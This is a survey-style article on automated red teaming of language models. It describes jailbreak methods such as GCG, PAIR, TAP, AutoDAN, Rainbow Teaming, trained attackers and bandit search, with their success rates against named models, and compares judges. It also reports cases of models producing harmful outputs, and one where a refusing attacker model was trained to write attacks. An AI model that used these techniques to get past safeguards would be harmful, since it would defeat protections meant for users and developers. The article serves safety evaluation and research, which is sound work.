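The fine-tuned attackers learned from pairs of requests, one that had succeeded five times out of five and one that had succeeded at most three times. Hu and colleagues removed the most similar successes from the training data to get more variety. They also added pairs in which both requests worked but one looked more like a real prompt, to get more natural wording. The attacker in the last row beats the untrained attacker on every measure, but it succeeds less often than the one trained for success alone.

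The most important result for novelty is that the attacker also improved on policies it had not trained on. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the nine policies that the untrained version already covered and tested it on the other five. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both groups. With more than 3,000 training pairs per policy, performance on the unseen policies started to fall, probably because the attacker was overfitting to tricks that worked on the nine. The gain on unseen policies is encouraging, but the judge already had definitions for all 14, so only the attacker was tested on unfamiliar policies.

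The paper's headline success rates come from a different procedure. For each of 200 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the attacker wrote 1,000 requests. Hu and colleagues tried these on small open models and sent the best 30 to the target, counting a behaviour as a success if any of the 30 worked. The success rate was 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On newer models, it was 70.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14% for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. With 30 tries per behaviour, an independent 10% chance of success on each try would already give a rate of 96%. With equal numbers of attacker queries, Jailbreak-Zero still beat two methods that refine prompts over many rounds, so the extra tries don't explain its whole advantage.

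### Abstractive red teaming: categories of ordinary queries

Most users are not trying to break a policy. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, looks for ordinary queries that lead a model to break its character specification, a list of principles for how an assistant should behave. The paper uses 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."

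They search for categories of query rather than single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They do this because an optimised prompt that breaks the model may never occur in real use, but if the model tends to fail across a whole category, it is likely to fail for anyone who asks something in that category.

Preparation takes a lot of data but no labelled failures. Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million opening messages from public chat datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message with ten attributes covering its topic, tone, style and format, and groups of one to four attributes became categories. On these data they trained a category generator, which writes plausible categories, and a query generator, which writes queries that fit a category. They also trained a reward model for each principle, using a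 language model's comparisons of which response was worse. To score a category *c*, they generate 16 queries, get one response to each, and average the 16 reward scores:

*R(c)* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₆) / 16.

They tried two search algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator to write categories that score higher, and leaves the query generator unchanged so that the queries stay natural. Query-category iteration changes no weights. It keeps the five worst query-response pairs found so far and asks Claude to describe what the queries have in common. Then it generates 240 new queries, some from parts of that description and some from random categories, and again keeps the worst five. If the description has five attributes, 40 queries use one attribute, 40 use two, and so on up to five, and the remaining 40 use random categories.

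The baseline samples categories at random, which Rahn and colleagues compare to simulating a deployment. Each method could send the target up to 102,400 queries. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against supporting illegal behaviour, the highest category score was −1.63 with random sampling, 2.13 with query-category iteration and 2.40 with reinforcement learning. Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting, and query-category iteration usually needed fewer queries to find a bad category. However, the scores have no natural unit and can't be interpreted as failure rates.

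A bigger problem with using these numbers as evidence of realistic failures is that, for the comparison, Rahn and colleagues switched off a filter that gives the lowest score to queries openly asking for bad behaviour. One of the winning categories, for the principle against abuse, consisted of instructions to be rude and aggressive, and included Spanish profanity. Users who write such instructions have little reason to object to being insulted.

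The examples found with the filter on are more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about its childhood when asked in casual Chinese for an essay about the Spring Festival. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks when asked for a list of prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud when asked for ten "grey market" car businesses with brief descriptions. It is debatable whether all of these are violations, since a list of things prisoners make is not obviously encouragement. Several of the seven models tested are also small or have since been replaced.

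They did measure a rate for one category, queries in Russian asking for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of responses, according to a language-model judge. Every change they tried to the language, city, source of complaints or format lowered the rate, so the category is a rather narrow local peak.

The number of failures to expect in deployment is

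queries × share of queries in the category × failure rate in the category.

If a service handled a billion queries a day and one in ten million fell in the Paris category, users would see about 29 of these responses daily. This calculation uses the measured rate of 29.2%, but the one in ten million is invented because public datasets don't include the share of a company's traffic that falls in each category. A category with many attributes may produce frequent failures but rarely come up in traffic.

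### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Safety policies and character principles mostly concern what a model says to a person. Models that write code or use tools can also fail by producing malware or leaking data, and ordinary content classifiers have been trained on few examples of these failures. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train one attacker that accepts any goal written in plain language, including goals that had no good evaluator during training.

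A large model, Qwen3-235B, first turns the goal into seeds by writing specific examples of the goal, ways of disguising a request, and a rubric for deciding whether a response achieves the goal. Each input to the attacker combines an example with a disguise. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, uses this input to write an attack. The target responds, and a judge model applies the rubric. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. Training used 36,220 inputs and no human labels of failures.

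Padmakumar and colleagues took the attacker's goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, and held some out of training. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals it trained on, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the held-out goals. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but it did worse on the validation goals used to choose between versions, so 29.35% is the safer figure to quote.

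The drop from 85% to 29.35% may partly reflect a change in how success was judged. A language model with a rubric judged the trained goals, while garak's detectors, many of them simple pattern-matching programs, judged the held-back ones. A detector can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. Comparing the two attackers on the held-back goals alone is cleaner, because the detectors judged both, and it shows a useful but modest gain of about eight percentage points.

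For some held-out goals, the attacker scored zero both before and after training. The seed generator had rewritten these goals so heavily that the attacker's goal no longer matched what the detector checked for. A tester who saw only the zero might conclude that the target was safe.

### How seeds narrow a search

A small set of seeds can limit the range of failures tested, and this is easy to miss because the number of tests keeps growing. Suppose a policy covers 20 equally common kinds of failure, and each seed lands on one of them at random. Five seeds would cover 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 4.5 kinds on average, and 50 seeds would cover 18.5. If the attacker only rewords its seeds, a thousand versions of each of the five will still cover 4.5 kinds on average. A rarer kind that accounts for 1% of seeds has only a 39% chance of appearing among 50.

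Real attackers move further from their seeds than that, but not always very far. Rahn and colleagues found that the starting queries heavily influenced the result of query-category iteration, and that it converged quickly. They therefore ran 15 separate searches each time and kept the best category, which reduces the effect of a bad start but doesn't broaden any single search. The general-purpose attacker tended to reuse the examples and disguises in its input, so much of its variety came from the seed generator.

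Giving the attacker a persona can help. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the baseline's successful prompts mostly used historical scenarios. When the attacker took on the personas of expert red-teamers, its successful prompts used a wider range of strategies, and its success rate rose to 16%, a relative increase of about 45% over the baseline. Personas of ordinary users, used on their own, produced more varied prompts than the baseline but a lower success rate.

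The variety a paper reports also depends on how it measures variety. Hu and colleagues first discard near-copies by comparing pairs of neighbouring tokens (roughly, words). "Write a fake story about the library closing" and "write a fake story about the school closing" share five of their nine distinct word pairs. That overlap of 0.56 is above the cutoff of one third, so only one would count. A model then turns each remaining successful attack into a vector, and a clustering program counts the topics. The count depends heavily on how close two vectors must be to share a topic, but the attacker trained for variety had the highest count at every setting they tried.

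When a policy has fewer than 1,000 successes, the program also has less to count, which may partly explain why steering towards users' wording lowered the topic count along with the success rate.

Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by the average similarity between pairs of attacks on the same goal. By that measure, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained models. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unseen goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. An average can make it hard to tell that a set of attacks is narrow. If attacks are split evenly between two unrelated subjects, with a similarity of 0.9 within each subject and 0.1 between them, the average is about 0.5. A set in which every pair is moderately similar can have the same average.

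All of these measures describe the prompts, not the weaknesses they expose in the target. Prompts on three hundred topics might all expose the same weakness, and two nearly identical prompts might expose different ones.

| Method | Coverage | Realism | Dependence on seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | One kind of failure at a time | Low; prompts repeat words and phrases | Needs a sample in which the failure already appears |
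| Hu and colleagues | Up to 13 of 14 policies | Readable; fidelity of 0.43 to 0.55 | Needs only the policy text, but can crowd onto a few themes |
| Rahn and colleagues | 12 principles, searched one at a time | Highest, if the filter is on | Strong for query-category iteration |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Any goal in plain language, with zero success on some | Elaborate role play and detailed instructions | Strong; attacks reuse the generated seeds |

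Abstractive red teaming is the best fit of the four for a developer worried about ordinary users. Jailbreak-Zero is better for checking a whole policy against people trying to break it. Neither would have helped Casper and colleagues much, because they had to read the outputs before they knew which labels they needed.

### Failure rates that depend on the generator

A test set written by a model has no known relation to what people ask. Suppose a target fails on half of all requests framed as fiction and on 0.1% of plain ones. If the generator frames 80% of its requests as fiction, the measured failure rate will be about 40%. If only 1% of users' requests are framed that way, the failure rate in use will be about 0.6%. To estimate the second rate from the first, a tester has to know how common each kind of request is in real use, which comes from observing deployed models. A fidelity score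 doesn't provide this information, since a prompt can be fluent and still be something nobody would ask.

In Jailbreak-Zero, fine-tuning the attacker raised the average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 21.1% to 56.2%. Both tests used the same target, judge and policies.

Low rates are just as hard to interpret. The untrained attacker stayed below the 10% threshold on five policies, and a developer could have concluded that the model was fairly safe there. After fine-tuning, the attacker exceeded the threshold on four of the five.

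## Experiments that search for failures of a particular model

Jailbreak-Zero's attacker improved by training on requests that had already worked against one target. Search methods depend on that kind of feedback throughout. They send the target an input, score the response, and use the score to choose the next input. This lets them find the weaknesses of a particular model, but they get very little feedback from a model that almost never fails.

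### The search objective

Most of these methods pursue some version of the same objective. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give a fairly full version for an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. In slightly simplified form, the attacker should write inputs *x* that maximise the average of

*R(y)* − *β* · *U(x)* + *λ* · *B(x)*

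where *y* is the target's response to *x*, and the tester sets the weights *β* and *λ*.

- *R(y)* is the judge's score for the response. The target may respond differently each time, so the attacker aims for a high expected score, which is the average over many responses. If the judge returns only 1 or 0 and makes no mistakes, an input's expected score is its elicitation probability.
- *U(x)* is a penalty for unnatural text. Hong and colleagues measure how far the attacker's choice of words has drifted from that of an ordinary language model. Without the penalty, the attacker may end up writing gibberish that happens to score well.
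- *B(x)* is a reward for novelty. Hong and colleagues compare each prompt with all the prompts that the attacker has written so far, looking at shared word sequences and at similarity of meaning.

In a made-up example, one prompt scores 0.9 but reads like gibberish (*U* = 0.5) and resembles prompts already found (*B* = 0.1). Another scores 0.6, reads naturally (*U* = 0.1) and is quite new (*B* = 0.8). With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the totals are 0.45 and 0.9, so training would favour the second prompt. If both weights were zero, it would favour the first.

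Without the novelty term, an attacker that finds a few working prompts can keep scoring by repeating them. Hong and colleagues tried simpler remedies on a small GPT-2 target. Raising *β* made the prompts more varied but less effective. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also added variety, though much less than the novelty term did. A bonus for keeping the attacker's choices random helped only slightly on its own. Comparing new prompts with old ones seems to be the important part.

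### Searching over tokens

The best-known early method drops the second and third terms and replaces the first with a stand-in. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes them to make a compliant reply more probable. At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would help, then tries the promising swaps and keeps the best.

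GCG needs the target model's weights to compute gradients, but the strings it finds sometimes work on other models. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch many of them.

It originally counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if the reply was nonsensical. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used the same criterion and printed the list of refusal phrases.

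### Revising after each reply

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, need no access to the target's weights. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt for one harmful goal and revises it based on the target's response. TAP explores several lines of revision as a tree and prunes the weak branches. Because a language model writes the prompts, they tend to be readable without an explicit penalty for unreadable text. Neither method promotes variety across goals, and somebody has to write each goal.

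AutoDAN evolves handwritten attack prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo stores tactics that worked so that it can reuse them. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, ran these and other attacks using requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | Success rate on Qwen2.5 7B | Success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Request without revision | 25.6% | 27.5% |
| GCG | 43.9% | No result |
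| PAIR | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 44.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 35.0% |

AutoDAN-Turbo was the strongest attack on Qwen and the weakest of those tried on Gemini. A tester who ran only that attack would have concluded that Gemini was far safer than Qwen, while one who ran only AutoDAN would have concluded that the two were similar.

### Evolving an archive of prompts

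Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, search for a whole collection of prompts at once. They keep an archive, a grid of 100 cells with ten risk categories (such as fraud) along one side and ten attack styles (such as role play) along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
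2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then its attack style.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original prompt.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt behind the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

The grid keeps the prompts varied because a very effective fraud prompt can't replace a weak prompt about violence. Without the similarity check, though, the search can still fill many cells with near-copies of one good prompt. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check, the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts overlapped much more.

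Those percentages describe the 100 prompts left in the archive after 2,000 rounds, each selected over other candidates for its cell. They are a poor guide to how often attempts succeeded during those rounds.

A separate comparison tested Rainbow Teaming and a version of PAIR that used the same rewriting model on 100 harmful behaviours. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 behaviours and PAIR on 11, even though PAIR produced twice as many prompts. According to a different classifier, the figures were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, but the number of failures it found depends heavily on which judge is right.

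### Training an attacker to write likely text

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's own weights so that it writes better attacks without a new search for each one. Hong and colleagues' method works this way. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, get variety from a different source. They generate many attack goals, each with its own success criterion, and then train the attacker on all of them. An attack earns the reward for a goal only if it meets that goal's criterion, which makes it harder for the attacker to rely on one trick.

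Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, put more weight on natural text. They borrow from adaptive stress testing, a technique from autonomous driving and robotics that looks for the likely ways in which a system could fail. Their reward for an attacker's text *a* and the target's continuation *y* is

*α* · unsafe(*y*) + *ζ* · unsafe(*a*, *y*) + *γ* · log *p*(*a*) / length(*a*).

The first two terms are Llama Guard's probabilities that the continuation is unsafe on its own and that the two texts are unsafe together. The last term is the average log probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's text, which is higher for text that the target might have written itself.

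Hardy and colleagues started from ordinary Reddit conversations and let the attacker and a Llama 3.1 8B target take three turns each. With *γ* = 0.25, 39.0% of the target's continuations were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative. The attacker's text was nearly as predictable as the best alternative's and much more predictable than that of AdvPrompter, another trained attacker. Counting both sides of the exchange raises the rate to 57.1%, but that figure can include the attacker's own unsafe text.

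Across all the methods compared, likelier text was more successful, yet training for unsafe responses alone pushed the attacker towards unlikely text. The likelihood term is therefore useful even to a tester who doesn't care about realism. However, the targets were pretrained models without safety tuning. The result shows that the method can find likely text that leads to unsafe continuations, but not whether it could do the same against a model that refuses.

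### Choosing among known queries and tactics

Testers who have large collections of harmful queries and jailbreak tactics can search for combinations that work. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics, which form about 672 million query-tactic pairs, far too many to try. An existing method, WildTeaming, draws combinations at random.

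Zymet and colleagues replaced the random draw with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses descriptions of the options to learn which ones are likely to succeed. For each attempt, the program draws 500 random combinations and represents every query and tactic as ten numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A tiny neural network then predicts how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program draws a random score for each combination from its predicted range and picks the combination with the highest score. An attacker model turns that combination into a prompt, the target responds, and the program uses the judge's verdict to update the network.

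The random scores keep the search from settling too early. If one combination has a predicted success rate of 0.30, give or take 0.02, and another has 0.20, give or take 0.15, the second will sometimes draw the higher score and be tried. A setting controls how wide the ranges are at the start. The results below are from tests against Llama 3 70B, with 10,000 attempts each.

| Choice of combinations | Successful attempts | Distinct queries that succeeded | Average similarity of successful attacks |
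|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, wide exploration | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, narrow exploration | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |

Wide exploration nearly doubled the success rate without making the attacks more alike. Narrow exploration succeeded about five times as often as random choice, but its attacks covered fewer themes. A developer who wants training data for many kinds of failure should probably prefer the wide setting, even though its success rate is much lower. Llama Guard 2 was the only judge in these runs, so some of the model's apparent weaknesses may be due to errors in judging.

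### Training attacker and target together

A developer can also use the attacks to improve the target during the search. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first hold the attacker fixed and train the target to respond safely. They then hold the target fixed, train the attacker to elicit unsafe responses from it, and repeat. The target also loses reward for refusing harmless requests, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

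On one set of adversarial prompts, this training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen2.5 7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. Wen and colleagues also prove that, at an ideal equilibrium, the target gives only safe responses if every prompt has a safe fallback. Actual training falls well short of that equilibrium. In a test with multi-turn attacks that counted a goal as achieved if any of ten strategies worked, the ASR fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

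It is less clear that continuing to train the attacker uncovers more failures. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker and trained only the target, the resulting model had an attack success rate of 12.7% on another set of adversarial prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method. The full method's model did comply with more of XSTest's safe questions, 94.5% against 81.2%. As evidence that the attacker discovers failures, they give examples in which it combined tactics, such as role play with translation. In tests between attackers and targets from different stages of training, the attackers improved at first, then more slowly as the targets improved.

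Joint training is more useful for hardening a model than for evaluating one. Many of the failures it finds are in intermediate versions of the target that nobody will release, so a tester still has to attack the final version.

### Before the first success

All these methods need some signal that one attempt was better than another, and a safety-tuned model may not provide one. The training rule in MAGIC shows the problem clearly. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same seed, and each attack's reward *r* becomes an advantage,

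*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with positive advantages more likely. If every attack in a group fails and receives the same reward, each *r* equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. With eight attacks per group, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, about 99.92% of groups would contain no success. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes a similar "chicken and egg" problem in a method that learns to produce prompts in proportion to their rewards, but whose training does not encourage it to search for the first successful prompts.

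Graded scores can help by ranking unsuccessful attacks. If a judge gives two refusals scores of 0.02 and 0.08, an attacker can build on the prompt that produced the second, even though neither prompt made the model fail. Samvelyan and colleagues get a similar effect by asking which of two responses is more unsafe. They prefer comparisons to scores partly because language-model judges agree with people more often when comparing two responses, and partly because a fixed scale can't register further improvement once a prompt reaches the top score.

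There is little evidence that graded scores lead to real failures in a hard target. ASTPrompter used graded scores throughout, but an untrained attacker already got unsafe continuations 2.6% of the time, so successes were available from the start. Hong and colleagues tested a safety-tuned target, Llama 2 7B Chat, which had produced no toxic responses in an earlier published test. Their attacker found 196 prompts that succeeded according to a toxicity classifier.

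The published examples cast doubt on the classifier's scores. In one, the model politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier rates the response 94% likely to be toxic. In another, the model declines to describe playing college football, saying the sport is unsafe. These responses are odd, and some are factually wrong, but they don't look toxic. A graded score can lead an attacker to the judge's errors as easily as to the target's failures.

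Token probabilities give a finer signal than sampled responses. A target model might refuse in every sampled response even as the probability of a compliant opening rises from one in a billion to one in a million. GCG can detect that increase and keep improving the prompt. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and GCG also needs the weights to compute gradients. A compliant opening can still be followed by a useless answer.

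In Wen and colleagues' comparison, GCG raised the success rate on Qwen from 25.6% to 43.9%. This shows that the signal is useful, but failures are not scarce in a model that complies with about a quarter of harmful requests without adversarial prompting.

More direct evidence supports practicing on a weaker model. Zymet and colleagues trained their bandit on Mistral 7B, where random combinations succeeded 25.2% of the time, and then used it against Llama 3 70B without further training. With narrow exploration, it succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for random choice. Training directly on Llama 3 raised the success rate to 45.0%, so practice on the easier model produced much of the benefit without requiring any successes on the harder one.

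Samvelyan and colleagues found that finished prompts transfer less reliably. Prompts from a Mistral archive succeeded on Llama 2 only 1% of the time, even with four responses to each, while prompts from a Llama 2 archive succeeded on Mistral 64% of the time. This asymmetry is unsurprising, because a search against an easy target can stop at prompts that a harder target would refuse. The bandit may have done better because it carries over a preference for certain queries and tactics, which its attacker uses to write new prompts. However, the two experiments used different targets and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

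Prompts found earlier can also serve as starting points. When Samvelyan and colleagues made Rainbow Teaming generate every candidate from scratch, it did worse at finding unsafe responses. In a similar experiment that searched for trivia questions a model answers incorrectly, reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the archive's cells, compared with 90% from scratch, and raised the average quality score from 0.79 to 0.91. Moving prompts between cells also helped, since an attack that works for one category may need only small changes to work for another.

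MAGIC also began with 8,800 existing attack prompts, but for a different reason. The model that Wen and colleagues wanted to use as an attacker kept refusing to write attacks, so they first used the prompts to train it to write them.

Practice and reuse are the best supported of these remedies, but both depend on failures already found in another model or another category. They help when such failures are rare in the target model, but much less when nobody has seen the failure before, because neither the archive's categories nor the bandit's list of queries will include it.

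### How the number of tries changes the result

The simplest search is to send the same request repeatedly. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 150 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 77.9% | 98.1% |
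| 5% | 5% | 92.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The jailbreaking comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for a method called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation sends each request under 49 different sampling settings, takes eight responses under each, and uses a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 responses. GCG took 500 steps to improve the string it adds to each request, but the comparison used only one response to the final version.

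If every request had a 1% chance of success per try, taking the best of 392 tries would give a success rate of 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. This is higher than the 0.89 Generation Exploitation achieved, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 can't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test could try 392 of the strings GCG produced during its 500 steps and count a success if any worked.

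They also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

The two results are compatible because higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether the tester tries each request once or 49 times. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests might succeed 92% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 2% of the time. A tester who tries each request once would still succeed on 20% of them on average, but one who tries each request up to 49 times would succeed on about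 70%.

Repeated sampling is a strong baseline for any method that gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from their audit, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The study that supplied the prompts reported a success rate of 88% on this model for the best of 17 jailbreaks, and below 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the prompts were also harmless, so the 83% overstates how often repeated sampling produced a real failure. But the same prompts inflated the jailbreaks' scores too, so the results still don't support the claim that elaborate attacks were much better than repeated sampling.

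More recently, Zymet and colleagues report success on 93.4% of HarmBench behaviours against Llama 3 70B, compared with 21.5% for PAIR and 24.4% for TAP. Their method had up to 150 tries per behaviour, after 10,000 practice attempts on the same target. By the same arithmetic, a 1.8% chance of success per try would be enough to reach 93.4% if all behaviours were equally difficult. The figures for PAIR and TAP come from another paper, so the gap is weak evidence about which search is more efficient. The earlier comparison between the bandit and random choice is much stronger evidence, because both had 10,000 attempts with the same attacker, target and judge.

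### What a search result establishes

A successful search shows that the failure exists and that someone with the stated budget and access to the model can find it. The budget has to include the number of tries per goal and any practice beforehand, and researchers should also report whether a judge picked the best response from many.

An unsuccessful search establishes much less than a successful one. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. On 300 prompts from other archives made for the same model, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the new archive had a success rate of 39%. The model had become considerably safer against this method, but testing it on a fixed set of old attacks greatly exaggerated the improvement.

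A developer can't use either kind of result to estimate how often users will meet a failure, because the measured rate depends on how the program chose its inputs, as it does with generated tests. Favouring likely text doesn't solve this, because ASTPrompter measures how likely the target would be to write the text when continuing a Reddit conversation, and people asking an assistant for help may write something quite different.

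## Experiments on judges: the same outputs, different verdicts

Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 harmful behaviours or on 7, depending on the judge. To find out which judge is more accurate, researchers have to give several judges the same responses and compare their verdicts with human labels.

### Eight judges on the same 1,040 responses

Wan and colleagues compared eight judges from published red-teaming papers on the same outputs. They attached GCG's adversarial strings to all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and sent them to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They ran GCG for only 100 steps, and the attack seldom worked. The paper's first author labelled every response by hand and counted 22 successes on Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 on Llama 3 (5.0%).

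One judge was the list of refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. Two of the prompts were for a score and two for a yes-or-no verdict, and one of each pair included written criteria for harm. The true positive rates, false positive rates and precision below are calculated from the paper's counts of missed successes, out of 48 successes, and false alarms, out of 992 other responses.

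| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% | 60% | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | .21 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% | 67% | .65 |
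| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% | 76% | .76 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% | 63% | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% | 83% | .81 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the human labels, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotator on 95.4% of the responses, while OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed on 92.3%.

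All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses, and all eight accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks, but they agreed on nearly all of the failed ones.

Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3. By the human labels, the models differed by four responses, which is well within chance. Only the Moderation result was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, although Moderation agreed least with the human annotator.

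The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only 5 of the 22 on Llama 2. Its low score for Llama 3 mainly reflects those misses.

Large differences between attacks remained regardless of the judge. Wan and colleagues also tested refusal-direction ablation, which edits the model's internals to remove a pattern of activity associated with refusing. Its measured success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge.

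They also tried a toxic-language classifier but left it out of the comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 successes, because most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions without toxic wording. An attacker trained against such a classifier would get no reward for successes like these.

The study's main weakness is that one person supplied all the human labels, using a guideline written after a pilot round. Another annotator might have labelled some responses differently, and with only 48 successes, a few changes would move the figures noticeably. Even if every label is right, the HarmBench classifier's true positive rate of 56% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 69%. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on a different jailbreaking method, used a stronger design to compare judges, in which three people independently labelled every sampled response without seeing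 the automatic verdicts.

The eight-judge study also used only English requests and two old target models, and it ran the four prompts only on GPT-4o. Newer judges could well rank differently.

### Different criteria, plain errors and cutoffs

Some of the disagreements come from differences in what the judges cover, not from mistakes. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. A tester who wants to count misinformation needs a different judge, even if this one is accurate on the harms it covers.

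The judge's false alarms are harder to excuse, because no reasonable criterion counts a refusal as a successful attack. On Llama 3, it flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of those contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons.

The cutoff for turning a score into a verdict can matter as much as the judge. One of the GPT-4o prompts rates harm from 1 to 5. If scores of 3 and above count as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4.6%. If only a 5 counts, as in some published work, the same scores give 1.3%. The other scoring prompt uses a scale from 0 to 10, and its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff moved, since most of its scores were 0 or 10.

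Published attacks also come with their own criteria for success, so a success rate copied from one of their papers depends on the criterion that paper used. According to *TRAP*, the judges released with PAIR and TAP count only the highest rating as a jailbreak and treat an unreadable verdict as the lowest rating, while AutoDAN's judge looks for refusal phrases.

A tester can estimate a judge's errors and correct for them, but this doesn't determine what should count as a failure. If judges disagree about that criterion, the tester has to choose a judge that applies the right one.

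### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at harder cases than the GCG experiment, using responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and kept the responses that the StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. Human raters scored 6,642 of these from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

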